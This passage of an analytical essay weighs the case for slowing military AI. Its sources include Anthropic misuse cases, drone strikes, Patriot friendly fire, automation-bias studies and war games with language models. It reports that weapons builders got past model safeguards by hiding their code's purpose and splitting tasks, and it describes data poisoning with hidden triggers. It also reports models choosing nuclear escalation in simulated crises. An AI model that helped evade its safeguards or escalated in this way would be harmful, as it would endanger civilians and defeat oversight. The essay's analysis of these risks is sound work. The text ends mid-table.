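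Defenders mostly lack their usual advantages against a contagious disease. They can hold a border by covering every point, but to stop a disease they would have to protect nearly everyone, because it can spread from a single gap. A drone that gets through hits one target, whereas an infected traveller can start a chain of thousands of cases. The cost-exchange ratio could favour the attacker enormously, since the attacker might need a small laboratory and the defender a vaccine for a whole population.

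Biological weapons are hard for attackers to use. As with chemical weapons, making and delivering an agent is harder than designing it, and large-scale work is easier for investigators to notice. A pathogen that spreads by itself would remove some of this difficulty, but experts disagree about whether AI can design one that works. Governments also have reason to hold back because a contagious weapon can infect their own people. A pathogen that affects only the enemy would avoid this risk, but human genetic variation and the complexity of the immune system would make it hard to create.

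Even if AI speeds up vaccine design, the vaccine still has to be tested in trials and manufactured while the disease spreads. Protective masks and clean indoor air avoid this delay because they work against airborne pathogens that nobody has seen before.

The case for slowing the release of dangerous capabilities is stronger for biological weapons than for drones. Armies already have drones in huge numbers and are learning to shoot them down. A would-be bioterrorist who doesn't know how to make a pathogen may depend on an AI model for that expertise, and delaying access to the model by a year would give defenders another year to stock masks and improve ventilation.

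## How quickly do the weapons reach rogue states and armed groups?

The time gained by a delay depends on how soon others catch up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one attempt, by a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in three weapons programmes. The cell wanted a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider, which steers through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

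Claude did the work of a small team of software engineers. The members ran several copies of the model at once and had them write guidance software, do research and check each other's code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through because the members hid the software's purpose and split the work into pieces that didn't reveal the whole plan.

There is little sign that the cell's designs worked. Within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, its members went back to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell ever fielded a weapon. It banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with partners in government and industry. By then the cell had built simulation software that runs offline, so it can keep testing designs without Claude.

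It is hard to tell how much the AI helped. Anthropic sees only the part of a programme that passes through its own models, and it notes that the people in its weapons cases already had hardware and expertise. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, a post on his security blog, Schneier (2026) expects more such cases because AI gives more people access to expertise. One commenter replied that undergraduates do similar work as a group project. Both could be right, because a student rocket and a missile that flies 2,000 kilometres differ mostly in their engines, materials and number of test flights, none of which Claude can supply.

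Anthropic doesn't say whom the cell worked for. The Houthis, who control most of northern Yemen, have been firing missiles at Israel since 2023, and United Nations investigators have traced their longer-range missiles to Iranian designs. If the cell belonged to the Houthis, it was trying to use AI to build a kind of weapon that its side had already received from a sponsor.

In May 2026 a small Russian team, probably freelancers, began using Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones that could pick targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards before Anthropic banned them. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence, says the models were noticeably worse at optimizing drone or missile software a year ago, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI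 campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The same investigation found a theft that fits the copying argument almost exactly. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts. They also copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components. There is no public evidence that the stolen software has reached a Russian weapon.

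### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. No pilot was flying it, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to Ukrainian commanders and drone experts, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it selected its own target, most likely the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

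The evidence is good but comes mostly from one side. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site in exile, lists what investigators found in this drone and in others from attacks on the city:

- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that attacked together sent no radio signals.
- They contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for robotics and similar projects.
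- Nobody had encrypted the computer, so the investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain and code for recognizing particular kinds of target.

The computer alone is weak evidence that the drone could choose its own target, since drones with a human pilot use similar computers for the last stretch of the flight. The missing antenna makes a pilot very unlikely, but a drone that follows a preset route doesn't need an antenna either. The evidence that the drone could choose comes from its code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed Bubynets.

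Even by Ukraine's account, people chose the petrol station and the drone chose the object within it. That is less autonomy than searching a city for people to attack, but more than Russian or Ukrainian drones had previously used at scale, when a pilot picked the target and the software only tracked it. Ukraine has also been testing target-selecting drones in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The spread of such weapons depends mostly on how easy their parts are to buy. The Nvidia computer in the Russian drone costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers do. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) takes this as a sign of how hard it is to keep technology from an adversary. Russia also didn't need an American weapon to copy. An armed group can buy the same computer from resellers.

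### Iran and North Korea

Both governments say they have AI-guided weapons, but either claim is difficult to check. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, announced an upgraded attack drone in October in *Iran unveils upgraded Arash-3 drone with heavier warhead, AI targeting* (2026). Two months earlier, its *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026) had credited the country with AI missile guidance and coordinated swarms. Iran had been at war with the United States and Israel that year, so it had good reason to want to look powerful.

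North Korea held its first exhibition devoted entirely to drones on 29 October. Kim Jong Un told the audience that high-level AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. State media had reported that he ordered mass production of attack drones in November 2024 and watched tests of AI-equipped versions in March 2025. Some of the weapons on show looked like the American Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles until its operator finds a target, but the resemblance is not evidence that they have similar guidance. ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026) notes that the organizers admitted no independent journalists and that nobody outside can verify the pictures.

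There is better evidence about what these countries give each other, because some of it has turned up in wreckage. The Shahed has now gone from Iran to Russia and, in improved form, at least partly back:

- Iranian combat drones reached Russia by August 2022, according to Margin Research's *Analyzing Iranian-Russian UAV Touchpoints and Innovation* (2026).
- Russia began making its own in 2023 with Iranian help, and FDD's Long War Journal (2026) puts output at about 2,700 a month by mid-2025.
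- Russian engineers then added jet engines, cameras and better protection against jamming to some of them. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports that military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson in one, probably for recognizing targets.
- In March 2026 American and European officials told the Associated Press that Russia was sending upgraded drones to Iran. DroneXL (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Russia was also supplying components, satellite pictures, and advice on how many drones to send and how high to fly them.

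The Kremlin called these reports false. But the Iranian drone that hit RAF Akrotiri, a British base in Cyprus, on 1 March contained a Russian satellite navigation module built to resist jamming. Quwa, a defence news site, reports that Ukraine first identified this module only in December 2025. The module spread from the war in Ukraine to an attack in the Mediterranean in about three months, or a little longer if Russia was using it before anyone noticed.

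Three months is far too short for Iran to have copied the module, but Russia could supply it directly. A sponsor can therefore cut the time the technology takes to spread from years to months. This module isn't an AI part, though, and the American official who spoke to the Associated Press didn't know whether Russia was sending any of its AI-piloted versions.

Sponsors also ration what they give. Every drone that Russia sends to Iran is one it can't fire at Ukraine. Lamson and Notte (2025) found that Russia's dependence on Iran had peaked while Iran's need for Russian help was still growing, which weakens Iran's bargaining position. One European official said the Iranians were deeply disappointed that Russia didn't help them in their 2025 war with Israel.

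China matters mostly as a supplier of parts. Bellini (2026), in *Chinese dual-use electronics are helping Iran and Russia build deadlier drones*, reports that Chinese engines and electronics with civilian uses end up in Iranian and Russian weapons. Maggard (2026), in *A Marriage of Convenience*, a study of Chinese and Russian weapons cooperation, describes joint work on launchers for drone swarms and academic research on automating unmanned vehicles. He classes the research as long-term cooperation. He finds that Beijing seems to hold back when a project doesn't serve its technological ambitions, because it needs Western markets and technology more than it needs Russia. So motors and circuit boards may move freely among these countries while China keeps its best AI work to itself.

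### Skills from other people's wars

Armed groups also learn by fighting. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines how this affects the danger from AI. Most research on AI and war concentrates on conflict between great powers, and the paper tests the assumption behind this focus, that smaller conflicts such as civil and proxy wars are a much less important source of catastrophe.

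They look at three ways in which smaller wars might do wider harm: by drawing in great powers, by making terrorists more dangerous, and by encouraging people to use AI systems they can't control. For each they draw up a chain of causes. Where the evidence allows, they turn the chain into a product of factors, which for terrorism is

expected harm = rate of attempts × chance of success × severity

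Kempkey and colleagues use case studies and earlier research to judge how likely each factor is to rise, without assigning numbers to the factors. They express these judgments in British intelligence's standard terms for probability. The judgments cover only direction, so a factor that is "highly likely" to rise might rise very little. They also depend on armed groups getting hold of capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues don't try to forecast when that will happen.

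On terrorism, they conclude that people in war zones learn what AI models and manuals can't teach them, including how to use a weapon under real conditions, get around countermeasures and fit it into existing tactics. They think this experience probably won't lead to more attempts at catastrophic attacks but will likely make the attempts more successful. They consider it nearly certain that AI-enabled weapons will spread from such wars, and say this is already visible. They cite estimates that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and a North Korean agreement to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that makes Shahed-type drones. They also say that lessons from Shaheds in Ukraine have influenced the design of weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

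North Korea shows how military skills can spread without weapon designs. South Korean intelligence says North Korea has sent more than 16,000 people to help Russia since October 2024, and that they have gained battlefield experience with drones and electronic warfare. Those who return home can train others.

The paper's most striking figures are from Mexico, where drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that skills are spreading from war zones, because the steepest rise, from 5 to 107, came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. There are reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, but Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in attacks came before those reports.

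The counts do show how fast an armed group can adopt a cheap weapon once it has learned to use it. None of this required AI, and Kempkey and colleagues caution that so far only human skill has spread, not knowledge of AI. That could change, because guidance software replaces some of the skill. Groups now have to train pilots for the difficult last seconds of a flight, and they would need less training if a program could fly those seconds.

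### The buffer in numbers

The adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before a capability becomes widely available, depends on how fast its cost falls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a capability has to become F times cheaper before a group can afford it, and its cost falls r-fold a year, the wait is

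years = log F ÷ log r

At Epoch's rate, the wait for a hundredfold fall in costs is log 100 ÷ log 13, or about 1.8 years. If a 13-fold fall took two years instead of one, r would be the square root of 13, about 3.6, and the wait would double.

| Necessary fall in cost | Wait if costs fall 13-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 100-fold | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
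| 1,000-fold | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |

A group with $1 million could afford a capability that costs $100 million today in 1.8 years, and a group with $100,000 could afford it less than a year after that. Misjudging a group's budget by a factor of ten therefore changes the answer by only 0.9 years, so the budget matters less than how fast costs fall.

Epoch's figure may not reflect how quickly these weapons spread. It measures what people pay for a given level of performance from a model, but a group that wants its own model also has to train, steal or download one. Matching a benchmark score is also easier than making software that works in a damp, vibrating drone under fire.

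The calculation also covers only software, and airframes, explosives and trained crews don't get 13 times cheaper every year. Russia has one of the world's largest arms industries and signed a $1.7 billion deal for Shahed technology, but it still began by assembling Iranian kits. Its factory has had to recruit workers abroad, including African women who say recruiters deceived them about the work.

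A weapon is ready when its slowest part is ready. Suppose an armed group starts work today on a long-range drone. It needs three years to set up a workshop and get explosives, needs one year to train crews, and must wait 1.8 years for the software. If it does all this in parallel, it has the drone in three years, and doubling the wait for software to 3.6 years delays the drone by only seven months. But a group that already has small drones and people to fly them, as the Mexican cartels do, lacks only the software, so the same change delays its weapon by the full 1.8 years.

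### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once a company publishes the weights of a capable model, a group no longer has to wait for costs to fall. It pays only for computers to run the model, and no one can ban its account. If an open-weight model appears eight months after the frontier model it matches, the buffer for anything that model can do is eight months, regardless of the figure in the table.

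Overall, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. For weapons software the gap varies a lot with the task. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models wrote flight software for a simulated drone, saw how it performed and revised it. These were some of the results for Claude Opus 5, the best of the models in the drone tests, and Kimi K3, the newest open-weight model that Anthropic tested:

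| Simulated task | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a load close to a stationary target | nearly 100% | 83% |
| Drop a load close to a slowly moving target | 76% | 53% |
| Fly into a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 15% |
| Fly into the same vehicle at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |

The open model is almost as good on the easiest task but hardly ever succeeds on the hardest of these, a difference that a single figure in months would hide. Kimi K3 ended up more than a hundred metres from its destination when the simulation interfered with satellite navigation, and Opus 5 did much better only against plain jamming. No model coped consistently with vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

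These are simulations, and a real battlefield is harder in most ways. But the models worked without the internet or an engineer to correct their mistakes, so Anthropic treats the scores as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. It warns that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety" and expects it to close eventually. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if governments become wary of open ones, but its own models got the most alarming scores.

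People who build weapons already combine hosted models like Claude with models on private networks. In one of the Chinese cases in the misuse report, a military researcher used Claude to write software for jamming and suppressing air defences, with targets in Taiwan as the default scenario. The researcher had connected the software to another model on a private network. Anthropic could close the Claude account but could not cut off access to the other model.

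Anthropic expects that, for now, many small groups and even some states will still lack the materials and manufacturing equipment to build these weapons, however capable their software is. It doesn't know how much AI will help them get around this.

### What a short head start implies

Both sides of the dispute can use these numbers to support their case. If a lead lasts 1.8 years, a country that pauses for two years loses all of it, so supporters of speed conclude that the country must not pause. Supporters of a slower pace reply that within two years adversaries will have whatever the country invents, and that few defences are ready that soon.

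A rough calculation shows why the length of the lead isn't enough to choose between fast and slow development. Suppose the leading country produces one new dangerous capability a year, hostile groups acquire each one after 1.8 years, and a defence takes three years from the capability's first appearance. On average, the leader then has 1.8 capabilities that nobody else has, and hostile groups have 1.2 that nobody can yet stop. If the leader produces one every two years instead, its advantage and its exposure both halve, to 0.9 and 0.6 capabilities.

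The result changes if slower development also means that existing capabilities get cheaper more slowly. If costs fall at half the speed, hostile groups need 3.6 years to acquire these capabilities, and the defence is ready more than six months before they do. The leader would then gain a great deal by slowing down. But costs fall because of work by many companies and universities, some of them in China, and much of that work is public. A single company or government that slowed down would probably have little effect on how fast costs fall.

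What a country slows also matters. The cell in Yemen used a commercial frontier model, the drones in Zaporizhzhia carried a consumer computer, and the Russian hackers took software from a company's network. None of these depended on an American or European army fielding an AI-enabled weapon. These cases support being careful with models, chips and source code much more than they support withholding finished weapons from soldiers.

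Using a weapon in combat gives the enemy a chance to examine it. In the clearest example so far, some of the experimental drones that Russia sent against Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and came down largely intact, with unencrypted computers inside. Ukraine, which is developing the same kind of drone, could look through the code.

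## Does haste make a military weaker?

A weapon that fails can hurt the army that owns it. It may kill that army's own soldiers, miss the enemy when it matters most or start a fight that nobody ordered. People who worry about hurried fielding expect AI to make such failures more likely for four reasons:

- The weapon meets conditions unlike the examples its software learned from.
- An enemy deliberately fools the software or corrupts its training data.
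- Operators trust the software more than they should.
- The weapon acts so fast that a clash grows before commanders understand it.

Slowing down here means fielding a weapon later, after more testing and training. The best-documented case is older than modern machine learning.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when a person authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, and when the army first fielded it in 1984, crews were told not to use the automatic mode.

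In 1991, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle every step. The army was delighted with Patriot. Hawley argued in 1992 that the army would run into trouble if it kept relying on the automatic mode, but failed to persuade it. The army then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this happened:

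- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them.
- The battery sent a coded radio challenge, but the Tornado didn't answer. Its transponder had a fault that the airmen didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification check.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

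The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen in the Tornado. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley thinks the officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The missile flew towards the false target, activated its seeker, found an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

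US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board named eight contributing factors, including a firing doctrine and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, similarly concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved 41,000 friendly flights and only nine enemy missiles to engage. It wanted operators to have more control.

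It also judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Patriot's automation protected a great many soldiers, although it also contributed to the deaths of three airmen.

Such a fault is hard to find by testing. Patriot hit two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. To be 95 percent sure that the error rate is lower than that, a tester needs about 60,000 independent trials without an error. But enemy missiles were so rare that even this low error rate meant two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

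The case supports the worry about over-trust better than the worry about haste. Patriot had been in service for 19 years, and its software followed rules that people had written. The army had plenty of time to fix the problem but didn't.

The shootdowns weakened the US military. After the second one, the US Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to fire, so in Hawley's view this removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

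### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate tricks

Machine learning adds a difficulty that Patriot's written rules didn't have. A neural network learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may not be what its engineers intended. If engineers train a drone on pictures of enemy trucks, nearly all of them on dirt roads, the network may learn to look partly for dirt roads. It will then do well on test pictures from the same collection but fail in a snowy city.

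More time helps if the engineers spend it collecting pictures from other places and seasons. But conditions change during a war, so a drone that spends a year in testing may arrive trained to recognize last year's vehicles. An army in that position needs to retrain and retest quickly more than it needs a long delay before first use.

An enemy can also create the unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In 2018 American researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign, and a program for reading road signs classified it as a speed limit sign. Paul Scharre describes a military example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent days training a camera system to detect US Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it unseen. The system had learned what walking people look like, and all eight reached it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir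 tree.

Such tricks are not new. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, recall the "electronic battlefield" of the Vietnam War, which the US Army's chief of staff thought might be as revolutionary as the tank. The Viet Cong beat its sensors with fairly simple countermeasures.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. An attacker slips examples into the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this to language models of very different sizes. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish. A trigger that made a targeting program ignore one kind of launcher would be far more useful to an enemy,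 and ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that trigger.

Poisoning has still been shown mainly in the laboratory, whereas armies have long used camouflage and decoys. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new frontier models leaves little time to look for hidden triggers. Waiting longer wouldn't guarantee finding them, and it wouldn't help against tricks that an enemy invents after seeing the weapon.

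### Who trusts the machine too much?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on AI among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured military aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each.

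After answering, participants in most rounds received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI program and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. The experimenters described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing both.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the suggestion came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with some, and 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

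Telling people that the AI was well tested raised the rate at which they changed their answers by less than two percentage points. The effect was larger among people who had done perfectly during practice, who changed their answers about 20 percent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 percent for one still in testing.

Some of the suggestions were right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, and the rates measure reliance directly but over-reliance only indirectly. Horowitz and Kahn also couldn't randomly assign people a background in AI, so other differences between participants may explain part of the curve. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, and no lives were at stake.

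Still, the results fit Hawley's account of crews who knew how to operate Patriot but not when to doubt it. If the curve holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave them trusting automation the most. Hawley argues that automation often requires more training, because people have to step in when something unusual happens. He considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice, even if the rules require human control.

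### When machines react to machines

Two automated forces could respond to each other within seconds. If each side's software treats the other's defensive move as an attack, the fighting can escalate before any commander understands how it began. Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped push share prices down by about 9 percent, though most of the loss disappeared within the hour. Exchanges can halt trading when prices collapse, but no equivalent authority can make both sides of a war stop fighting.

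The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells Michael Horowitz's thought experiment about the Cuban missile crisis, in which autonomous American ships blockade Cuba and fire automatically on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If Moscow believed the ships would do this, it might be less willing to test the blockade. But it might also think the Americans were bluffing, or a ship might malfunction and fire the first shot.

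In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and his co-authors studied escalation by having language models play the leaders of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, though the models tested are now long out of date.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model that it was an accident.

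Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice.

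Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler method on a much larger scale. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose actual use less than 2 percent of the time.

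GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the contrast isn't due only to different models. Part of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in 28 percent of games that long, and it would need a chance of about 6 percent per turn to reach 64 percent. The rest probably comes from the format, since Payne's models had opponents to beat.

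Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for a commander is that the models' advice was unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Gemini was both the most consistent model and the most likely to choose nuclear use, so consistency wasn't a sign of restraint.

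Neither study shows what would happen in a real crisis. Nothing is at stake for a model in a game, and neither experiment gave people the same scenarios for comparison. Multiple choice also leaves out options such as consulting an ally. In a small sample where Jensen and colleagues let the models reject every option, the models did so in 19 percent of crisis answers, mostly to combine options or attach conditions. Above all, a simulation without human commanders can't show whether commanders would follow the advice. Simulations can still reveal that a model changes its advice under a deadline or when someone asks again, which is a good reason for a headquarters to test the particular system it plans to use.

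### AI in nuclear command

The Pentagon isn't in a hurry to put AI into nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) find that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work, though some work continues, such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers. They also see modest diplomatic progress, such as China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

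Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some such commitment, by Jensen and colleagues' count. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, is more worried in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission because it helps analyse huge streams of data. This is compatible with Scharre and Depp's view, since analysing data is very different from launching missiles. But Kimball fears that faster analysis will leave people less time to examine the plans and decisions based on it.

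A promise of human control doesn't settle that. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he distrusted the new system. Unlike the Patriot crews, he had a reason to doubt the screen and the confidence to act on that doubt.

### Recent failures and what caused them

Recent incidents are weaker evidence than the Patriot shootdowns because the public knows about them mostly from news reports, not full inquiries.

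The clearest examples are naval. In August 2025 Reuters reported on two accidents during US Navy tests of drone boats. In one, a boat stalled off California and another ran into it and flew over its deck. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The accidents are well established, and there is video of the collision, but the causes are less certain. A source told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error had caused them, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

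In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats using software from the company Anduril had stopped working during a Navy exercise. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development. That is a fair answer for a test, provided the Navy fixes the faults before it depends on the boats.

The most serious case is a strike that hit a girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than a hundred people, most of them children. American newspapers reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry blamed the United States and traced the error to outdated target data. Critics suspected that AI had contributed, because the military was using Maven to produce targets quickly. The reports didn't establish that software had picked the school, and outdated data can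 mislead human planners too. Speed may still have contributed if it left people less time to check each target, but this is only an inference.

### Replies from people who want to move fast

People make these mistakes without any automation. In the third friendly-fire incident that the Defense Science Board examined, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Supporters of autonomous weapons add that machines don't get tired or seek revenge. So the fair comparison is between a weapon's errors and those of the people or older equipment it would replace. Hawley accepts a version of this argument. He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling every step, and that in that case trusting the automation too little is as dangerous as trusting it too much.

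Delay can also cost lives. Further testing is worthwhile when

chance that testing prevents a disaster × lives lost in the disaster > lives the weapon saves each month × months of delay

Suppose six more months of testing has a 10 percent chance of preventing an accident that would kill 50 people, so that it saves five lives on average. If the weapon would save two soldiers a month, twelve soldiers die because of the delay, and the army should field it now. In peacetime the weapon may save nobody during those months, and the testing is then clearly worth it. This comparison leaves out indirect harms, such as losing the use of the weapon after an accident, as happened with Patriot.

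Fielding a weapon in small numbers is a way to test it. Hawley's evidence supports this too. He wants crews to build trust gradually by learning from experience when they can rely on the system, and he criticizes a development process that leaves most evaluation until it is too late to change the design. But a small trial mostly reveals common faults. If a weapon misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 20,000, a trial with 500 flights has about a 2 percent chance of exposing the problem. Soldiers also have to report what goes wrong, and someone has to be able to stop wider deployment.

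### Cuts to independent testing

In the United States, much of that job falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office checks whether they are realistic and interprets the results. CBS News reported in 2025 that the office was evaluating more than 230 weapon systems.

Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. Cockayne (2025) reported that it had 94 employees and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The cut was deeper when measured by authorized civilian posts, which went from 126 to 30, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. He argued in the memo that redundant work in the office was affecting the department's ability to deploy weapons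 "rapidly and effectively" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025).

So Hegseth presented less oversight as a way to gain speed. Unnamed sources also alleged that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, Trump's missile-defence project, had helped trigger the cuts, according to *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025).

The best evidence on the reorganization's effects comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, which partly supports Hegseth. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

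The gap is widest in the Pentagon's fastest programmes. In February 2026, by Scanlon's account, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track for prototypes and early fielding. Its staff warned that the services could use such tracks to avoid tests required by law. The separate office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 posts that month, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

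This is good evidence that the Pentagon has given up some independent checking to move faster. It isn't yet evidence that American weapons have become worse, because GAO described a risk and didn't trace any accident to the cuts. Such evidence may now be harder to get, because the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports in August 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Outsiders will be less likely to learn about a fault before soldiers do.

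## Would rivals slow down too?

Suppose two rival states must each choose between racing and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
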